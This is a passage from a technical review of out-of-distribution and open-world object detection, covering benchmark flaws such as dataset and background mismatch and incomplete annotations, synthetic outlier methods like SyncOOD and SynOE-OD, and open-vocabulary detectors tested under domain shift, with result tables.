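*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) proposes checking whether a score depends only on objects by computing the AUROC between boxes from the known images and boxes from the unknown images, using only boxes that contain no object. Such a score should get 50%, since neither a patch of road nor a patch of kitchen floor is a known object. A score that gets 90% can distinguish the datasets by their backgrounds alone.

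Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis in which VOS's advantage largely disappeared when known and unknown objects both came from COCO. This supports the idea that VOS at least partly learned differences between datasets. VOS also improves results little on the repaired near sets, which points in a similar direction.

Datasets also differ in box size, which can affect the scores. A distant car in a driving scene fills a small box, and small boxes may score as less familiar whatever they contain. In a constructed example from Lee and colleagues, unknown objects always lie two units farther out than known ones of the same size, but small and large boxes have different typical distances. Using a separate threshold for each size instead of a single threshold raises the AUROC from 71% to 92%.

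Lee and colleagues' own method, PLUM, compares each box only with known boxes of similar size, and separates boxes that touch the image border from those that don't. It needs no virtual unknowns or retraining. With VOC as the known dataset, its AUROC is 91.5% on COCO and 94.5% on OpenImages. With BDD100K, it is 95.1% and 97.5%. These scores are high, but they come from the same mismatched datasets. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that features pooled inside a box still carry some information from outside it.

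Image classification offers a test without this mismatch. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found 655 images in ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 categories. These images went through the same collection process as the known ones, so a classifier can't use a difference in source to reject them. No combination of classifier and score had an FPR95 below 51%. On NINCO, the hand-checked set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built from outside images, the best FPR95 was 3.8 times lower.

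The missing dataset cue is only one possible reason for that gap. Another is that the images would be difficult in any test. They ended up in ImageNet because people mistook them for a known category, and more than half show a close relative of that category, such as another breed.

### When the annotations are incomplete

Counting annotated objects solves the problem of ignored images, but it depends on the annotations being complete. Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that their unknown-object images contain unlabelled unknown objects. If a detector flags one, the detection counts as a mistake in unknown precision. They therefore keep AUROC and FPR95 alongside the other measures.

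Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, show how much complete labels can change the results. They started from COCO-Mixed, a set of 897 images in which the 80 COCO categories are known and everything else is unknown. They removed a few ambiguous images and labelled many objects that earlier annotators had missed, such as traffic cones, and a second annotator checked the work. The new set, COCO-Open, has 890 images and 1,853 labelled unknown objects, up from 433.

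The tests covered five detectors built on Deformable DETR. Recall on unknown objects is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than using the usual threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Recall: COCO-Mixed | Recall: COCO-Open | AOSE: COCO-Mixed | AOSE: COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8 | 13.5 | 1,296 | 3,755 |
| CAT | 15.9 | 9.6 | 1,343 | 4,131 |
| PROB | 46.9 | 37.6 | 770 | 1,855 |
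| HYP-OW | 48.7 | 37.5 | 326 | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 48.1 | 39.2 | 104 | 308 |

Every detector has lower recall on COCO-Open, although the images are nearly the same. The objects the first annotators labelled were evidently easier to find, perhaps because they were larger or more prominent. Incomplete annotation can therefore make recall look too high, while it makes unknown precision look too low. It also affects the ranking, since HYP-OW has the highest recall on the old labels and NAN-SPOT on the new ones.

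AOSE roughly triples, but the number of annotated unknown objects more than quadruples, so errors per unknown object fall. AOSE must count more than one box on some objects, because CAT's 4,131 errors exceed the number of unknown objects.

NAN-SPOT, Zhang and colleagues' own method, leaves a trained Deformable DETR unchanged and adds a small classifier that estimates objectness. The classifier's inputs are the detector's confidence, the size and position of the box, and the negative-aware norm. This norm is the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector divided by the number of positive entries. For example, (4, 2, 0, 0) gives 3 and (2, 2, 1, 1) gives 1.5, although both sum to 6.

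The norm contributes less than the method's name suggests. Without it, recall on COCO-Open is still 37.4%, about the same as PROB's. The classifier trains on about 400 images with labelled unknown objects, which ODU-OD's rules would not allow. The method's low AOSE is still a good result, because it labels far fewer unknown objects as known than HYP-OW does and finds slightly more of them.

More careful annotation can't settle every case, because people disagree about what counts as an object. Zhang and colleagues removed pictures such as a bowl of soup, where it is unclear whether each piece of vegetable should have its own box. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Proposals*, cite an argument that open-set detection is ill-posed if "unknown" means any category absent from training. Under the suggested remedy, users name a broad class, such as "animal", and only new kinds within it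 count as unknown. A deer would count, but a piece of carrot would not. However, a detector tested this way would get no credit for finding a sofa on the road.

Tang and colleagues also point out that detectors often draw several boxes on one object and label some of them known and others unknown. Non-maximum suppression doesn't reliably remove the conflicting boxes. If it runs separately for each label, a "horse" box and an "unknown" box can both remain on the same deer. An evaluator might then count the deer as found even though the rest of the system receives two conflicting labels.

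### A test with four cells

A fairer test for ODU-OD would report results for all four combinations of known or unknown objects and source or unseen domains. In each domain, both kinds of object should come from the same images, so that a detector can't use differences between datasets to tell them apart. Developers would set the threshold once, on separate source-domain images, and use it for all four combinations.

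Three invented detectors show why all four are necessary. The table gives the share of boxes that each accepts as known:

| What the detector does | Known, source | Known, unseen | Unknown, source | Unknown, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises objects | 95% | 90% | 20% | 25% |
| Recognises source imagery | 95% | 15% | 90% | 10% |
| Accepts almost everything | 95% | 94% | 85% | 85% |

The usual test with BDD100K resembles comparing the first and last cells. It would give the first detector an FPR95 of 25% and the second 10%, so the worse detector would rank higher. In the middle columns, the second detector rejects most cars in fog and accepts most deer on clear days. Each cell should also include the number of objects without an adequate box, because otherwise a detector could improve its results by missing difficult objects.

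Wu and Deng's restyled images cover both known and unknown objects in unseen domains, provided that the known objects were restyled too. But the known and unknown objects still come from different datasets, and FPR95 uses a threshold recalculated for the new style.

The robotics study by Fontanel and colleagues comes closer to testing this task. Its known and unknown objects come from the same collections, and its classifiers keep their thresholds from the source domain when tested in a new one. But the study didn't test detectors, and its overall score combines the results for known and unknown objects.

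The closest tests for detectors withhold categories from Cityscapes. Yuan and colleagues measured known-class mAP, unknown recall and AOSE in fog, while Li and colleagues also tested on Cityscapes itself. Known and unknown objects share the same scenes in these tests, so a detector can't tell them apart by recognising the dataset. These measures don't show how many cars a detector finds in fog but labels unknown. Because Foggy Cityscapes reuses the Cityscapes scenes, researchers could measure results for both known and unknown objects, in clear weather and in fog, without collecting or annotating new images.

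## What changes when outside data is allowed

The ban on auxiliary data covers the images a detector trains on, but not the weights it starts from. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes traditional open-world detectors, which label objects "unknown" and learn new categories over time, as built on networks pretrained on ImageNet. One of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is "zebra". If such a detector then trains on VOC, zebras count as unknown, although part of its network has already learned to tell them from horses.

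### What the starting weights already contain

| Starting weights | Training data behind them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Images without labels | DOAT |
| ImageNet classifier | Images with category labels | Many open-world detectors |
| COCO detector | Images with labelled boxes | RT-DETR in the FindMeIfYouCan tests |
| CLIP | Images with captions | Many open-vocabulary detectors |

DOAT is fairly consistent with the purpose of the ban on auxiliary data. DINO's network may have been trained on pictures of zebras, but without labels identifying them. Using COCO weights clearly breaks the ban. It's hard to say how much starting from ImageNet weights helps, because the experiments described so far don't vary the starting weights while keeping the rest of the detector the same.

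The restyled test images for WFS also depend on an outside model, since Clipstyler uses CLIP. This could favour a detector that learned about styles from CLIP, because CLIP would have shaped both its training and its test. Using CLIP to restyle test images doesn't break a rule about training data.

*What Remains OOD?* (2026) argues that vision-language pretraining undermines any fixed line between known and unknown categories, so it tests which concepts each of 37 vision-language models fails to recognise. This is sensible for models trained on web-scale data, but it makes their scores harder to compare because "unknown" means something different for each model.

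### For and against the ban

The main argument for banning outside data is that nobody can list all unknown objects in advance. A detector trained to reject deer and sofas may still mistake a fallen road sign for a known object. Outlier images can also contain known objects, as people and dining tables did in the hand-checked test sets, and drawing boxes around unlisted objects takes a lot of work.

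A company that builds driving systems has no reason to ignore photographs of deer if it has them. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* that outliers made from a detector's own features stay biased towards the source dataset.

Banning outside data is useful as an experimental control but makes little sense as an engineering rule. The ban lets researchers measure what a method can achieve without examples of unknown objects, which matters because any list of such objects will leave some out. It lowers performance by as much as outside data would improve the same detector on the same test.

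### Painting new objects into training images

SyncOOD, the method of Liu and colleagues, comes close to measuring that cost. It replaces known objects in the training images with new ones:

1. The language model GPT-4 suggests objects of similar size and use that aren't on the list of known categories, such as a mannequin or a scarecrow for "person".
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion paints the new object over the old one and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
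3. SAM, a model that outlines objects, fits a new box. SyncOOD discards the object if this box overlaps too little with the old one.
4. SyncOOD compares the detector's features for the old and new objects and keeps pairs of intermediate similarity. Very similar pairs often come from failed edits, and very dissimilar ones from distorted pictures.

It then trains a small three-layer classifier to separate the known objects from the painted ones. The detector itself doesn't change, so its known-class mAP stays the same. The test sets and metric match those for VOS and its successors. The table shows FPR95:

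| Method | Outside images | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | No | 47.53 | 51.33 | 44.27 | 35.54 |
| DFDD | No | 41.34 | 44.52 | 30.71 | 22.67 |
| SAFE | No | 47.40 | 20.06 | 32.56 | 16.04 |
| SyncOOD | Yes | 36.44 | 13.34 | 22.67 | 12.96 |

SyncOOD has the lowest FPR95 in every column, but outside images explain only part of its lead. On VOC with OpenImages, its FPR95 is 31 points lower than DFDD's. SAFE, which trains on perturbed versions of known inputs, closes most of that gap without outside images. Both SAFE and SyncOOD train a separate classifier on features from several detector layers, so this design probably accounts for much of the difference.

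The fairest estimate of how much outside data helps comes from rerunning SAFE on the same trained detector that SyncOOD used. SAFE's FPR95 was 50.86 on COCO and 23.60 on OpenImages. Replacing its perturbed inputs with painted objects lowered these figures by about 14 and 10 points, a substantial improvement that is lost when outside data is banned. However, SyncOOD's AUROC on VOC with COCO is only 86.52, below VOS (88.70) and DFDD (90.79), so its advantage there depends on the threshold.

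Images of new objects don't help much by themselves. When Liu and colleagues generated separate images of the new objects, FPR95 on COCO was 51.99, worse than VOS. They found that even small changes to the background altered the features of the object in front of it, so a classifier trained on such images can learn to recognise an unfamiliar background. The number of edited images mattered far less. Cutting it from 14,000 to 2,000 raised FPR95 by only about one point.

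To keep the test fair, Liu and colleagues removed suggested objects that matched the test's unknown categories. Stable Diffusion must still have learned from pictures of many of these objects, so using it indirectly breaks the ban on them. A company would have no reason to remove the matching suggestions and might get better results by keeping them.

SyncOOD also can't recover a deer that never received a box, and Liu and colleagues didn't test it in an unseen domain. But its painted objects share the scene and lighting of the known ones, which might help in fog for the same reason as MPD's preserved style.

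### Training the detector to find the painted objects

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing bounding boxes. Its method, SynOE-OD, also paints unusual objects into street scenes, either over known objects or on empty road, but then trains the whole detector to find them as an additional "unknown" category.

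Even synthetic outliers can overlap with known classes. For example, when prompted to replace a car with a penguin, Stable Diffusion sometimes generated another car. SynOE-OD uses Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, to find these failed edits and restore the original picture. This step discarded 11% of the attempted edits.

Ilyas and colleagues trained VOS and SynOE-OD on NuImages driving scenes and tested them on real photographs of obstacles on roads. They also tested a detector trained without outliers, counting every box it drew as "unknown". The AP column averages over several IoU thresholds:

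| Training | AP, obstacles | Obstacles found | False detections | Known-class mAP on NuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 11.3 | 25.5% | 144 | 42.2 |
| VOS | 1.4 | 2.9% | 17 | 42.0 |
| SynOE-OD | 47.6 | 85.2% | 471 | 40.6 |

VOS finds almost nothing because its virtual unknowns train the detector to classify boxes but have little influence on whether it proposes them. This result is strong evidence that a source-only method with a reasonable FPR95 can be nearly useless for finding obstacles. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the painted objects alone, because SynOE-OD also had outside data from COCO, on which its starting detector was trained.

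The gain also depends on the test set. On RoadAnomaly, a set of web photographs with different viewpoints and dense groups of unusual objects, SynOE-OD found 57.3% of the unknown objects, slightly fewer than the 60.9% found by the detector without outliers. But it made only 1,222 false detections, compared with 6,772 for the other detector.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that accurate boxes and labels for the painted objects mattered more than the number or kind of objects. If this holds outside street scenes, it weakens the argument that outliers help only if someone can list the right ones.

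These tests are closer to ODU-OD than SyncOOD's tests are, because the obstacle photographs and the training images come from different datasets. But the tests scored known objects only on NuImages, so the results don't show how many cars SynOE-OD would label "unknown" in a new domain.

### Why a name is not the same as "unknown"

An open-vocabulary detector takes category names as text input instead of using a fixed list. A text encoder turns each name into a vector t_k, and the detector turns each region into a vector r. The detector labels the region with the name whose vector points in the most similar direction, if the similarity is high enough. Adding "deer" to the prompts may be enough to find the deer, without training on deer boxes.

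A person who types "deer" has already anticipated deer, whereas ODU-OD assumes that nobody has anticipated the unknown objects. If the only prompts are "car" and "pedestrian", the detector still mishandles unknown objects. According to Li and colleagues, it tends to give an unlisted object the nearest listed name if the two are similar, and to ignore the object otherwise.

Naming a region means finding the t_k closest to r. Recognising an unknown object requires two other judgements, that the region contains an object and that none of the names fits. A poor match with every name isn't enough, because a patch of road also matches "car" and "pedestrian" poorly.

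Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OW-OVD*, provide a good measure of the difference. They used the same kind of open-vocabulary detector with different prompts for the unknown objects. The table shows average precision for unknown objects in two COCO-based tests:

| How the detector looks for unknown objects | 20 VOC categories known | People, animals and vehicles known |
|---|---|---|
| Their true names | 23.8 | 54.6 |
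| Names guessed by a language model | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet names, without the true ones | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| OW-OVD | 8.6 | 23.0 |

The detector finds and labels many of the objects when given the right names, so it can evidently recognize them visually, but its precision is almost zero without those names. The ImageNet row is low partly because it leaves out every correct name. The result for guessed names is more interesting, since a developer without a list would have to guess.

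Results with a generic prompt such as "object" depend heavily on its wording. *WayPOP* (2026) tested ODISE, a model that outlines objects from text prompts. With "unknown object" as the prompt, its quality score for unknown objects was 7.7. Adding "unseen object", "novel object" and "foreign object" raised it to 17.4, while the score for known objects hardly changed. A developer without examples of unknown objects has no good way to choose between such prompts.

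Some detectors need no prompt but still rely on a list of names. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) points out that the prompt-free mode of the detector YOLOE picks each name from a fixed built-in vocabulary.

### Flagging what no prompt names

OW-OVD describes unknown objects using a long list of attributes, such as shape, texture and material, generated by a language model. It compares each attribute with the training images and prefers attributes that match annotated and unannotated regions about equally well, while avoiding near-duplicates. These attributes are meant to apply to objects in general. At test time, OW-OVD combines a region's similarity to them with the detector's uncertainty about the known categories.

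This selection rule is risky because most unannotated regions are background. An attribute that fits cars and road surface equally well is little help in identifying objects. This may be one reason OW-OVD finds 50% of the unknown objects in the VOC-based test but has an average precision of only 8.6.

Li and colleagues construct a vector for "unknown" directly. They start with the text vector w₀ for "object" and subtract the average direction w̄ of the known categories:

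w_unknown = w₀ − α w̄/‖w̄‖.

Suppose the known categories point in the direction (1, 0), a sofa on the road in the direction (0, 1), and the prompt "object" is (0.8, 0.6). The prompt is then more similar to the known categories (0.8) than to the sofa (0.6). With α = 0.5, the new vector is (0.3, 0.6), and its similarity becomes 0.45 to the known categories and 0.89 to the sofa.

A deer that resembles a known category could still be mistaken for it, so Li and colleagues also train a separate module for each known category. Each module pulls its category's features towards a reference vector and pushes other features away. A region far from every reference vector is labelled "unknown", even if its best match is a known name.

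The VOC-based test here is the same as in the last table. On nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, only vehicles are known at first:

| Detector | Unknown recall, VOC-based test | AOSE, VOC-based test | Unknown recall, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROB | 19.4 | 5,195 | 0.5 |
| EO-OWOD | 24.6 | 4,148 | 1.4 |
| YOLO-World, prompted with "object" | 16.6 | 9,070 | 2.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 73.5 | 1,038 | 45.5 |

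PROB and EO-OWOD don't use vision-language pretraining. Li and colleagues' detector uses the frozen weights of YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector trained partly on Objects365, which has labelled boxes for 365 everyday categories. Its training therefore covered many of the "unknown" objects in these tests, especially in nuScenes, where they include pedestrians. Source-only detectors trained to detect only vehicles also did very badly at detecting people in BDD100K, so outside data may help most in this case.

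YOLO-World has the same pretraining, yet with the prompt "object" it finds only 2.1% of the unknown objects in nuScenes. The detector evidently needs a method for flagging unknown objects before it can use the knowledge from pretraining. In nuScenes, the new "unknown" vector and tuned category vectors raised recall to 24.5% but increased AOSE from 12,316 to 18,241. Adding the category modules raised recall to 45.5% and cut AOSE to 1,724.

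None of these recall figures can be compared with the FPR95 values of VOS, DFDD or WFS.

### New names in 15 domains

Zhang and colleagues' ODOV introduced OD-LVIS, a benchmark with 46,949 images and 1,203 categories. Its 15 domains are nine artistic styles, such as oil paintings and cartoons, and six imaging conditions: rain, haze, changed lighting, low resolution, noise and blur. In the main setting, detectors train on natural photographs with 866 of the categories, and the other 337 are new.

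Zhang and colleagues' own detector, DVtor, builds on a frozen CLIP-type network. A language model describes each category by features that don't depend on style, such as an airplane's long wings. A small network extracts the style of the test image and adds it to the vector for each description, so the detector compares a sketched airplane with a vector closer to "airplane in a sketch".

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ExDet*, improve an existing detector without retraining it. They estimate how a category would look in a new domain from the difference between two texts:

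v_rainy car = v_car + (t_rainy car − t_car).

If v_car is (5, 2), t_car is (1, 1) and t_rainy car is (0.5, 2), the estimate is (4.5, 3). ExDet trains a small network to move such vectors back towards the vector for an ordinary car. ExDet also rescores the detector's proposals to favour regions that match text descriptions of foreground objects.

ExDet synthesizes features too, but its synthetic vectors represent named objects in new conditions, whereas those in VOS represent unknown objects. It also needs the names of all the test categories and a prepared list of domains, such as "rainy" and "oil painting", so it is given the domains' names in advance but not their images.

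The table compares average precision over all categories on ordinary photographs (OV-LVIS) and on OD-LVIS. The last three rows use the same large network:

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | 15 domains |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOE | 35.2 | 10.3 |
| YOLO-World | 28.7 | 20.2 |
| F-ViT, the starting point for DVtor and ExDet | 36.0 | 22.2 |
| DVtor | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| ExDet | 38.0 | 25.2 |

Pretraining on large collections doesn't solve covariate shift. Every detector in the table loses at least 8 points in the new domains, and YOLOE falls from well above YOLO-World to about half its score. ExDet beats F-ViT by 3.0 points in the new domains, but also by 2.0 points on ordinary photographs, so most of its gain may have little to do with the change of domain.

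The type of domain also matters a lot. A smaller version of F-ViT fell from 26.5 to 20.7 in the stronger of two haze levels, but to 12.3 with strong noise.

ExDet scores slightly higher on the 337 new categories (26.3) than on the frequent ones it trained on (25.3). The new categories are new only to the detector's box training. The underlying network has already learned from captioned images, and the detector is given every category name at test time, so the result is less remarkable than it would be for truly unknown objects. OD-LVIS therefore measures naming in unseen domains and does not test whether a detector can flag an object that nobody has named.

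Detection also gets slower. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, the smaller version of F-ViT processes 21.2 images per second. DVtor processes 15.2 with the same network and ExDet 12.6, while two other open-vocabulary detectors, OV-DQUO and MM-OVOD, process only 2.3 and 2.1. A car at 70 mph travels about 2.5 metres between images at ExDet's speed and 15 metres at MM-OVOD's. The ExDet version timed here scores 18.8 on OD-LVIS, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the speed of the larger version, which scores 25.2.

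Vision-language models also struggled with unusual images in other recent tests. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected 40,000 pairs of objects and categories for *OODBench* that differ from typical training data, and the models did notably worse on them even when the categories were common. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (2025) tested six open-vocabulary detectors on COCO images with compression, noise, blur and altered brightness, and all six lost much of their accuracy when the degradation was severe.

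Both tests use objects from named categories. The nuScenes test is closer to the task of detecting a deer in fog, because it requires detectors to flag unknown objects and its scenes include difficult weather. But Li and colleagues report a single recall figure, 45.5%, for all conditions, so recall in bad weather isn't known.
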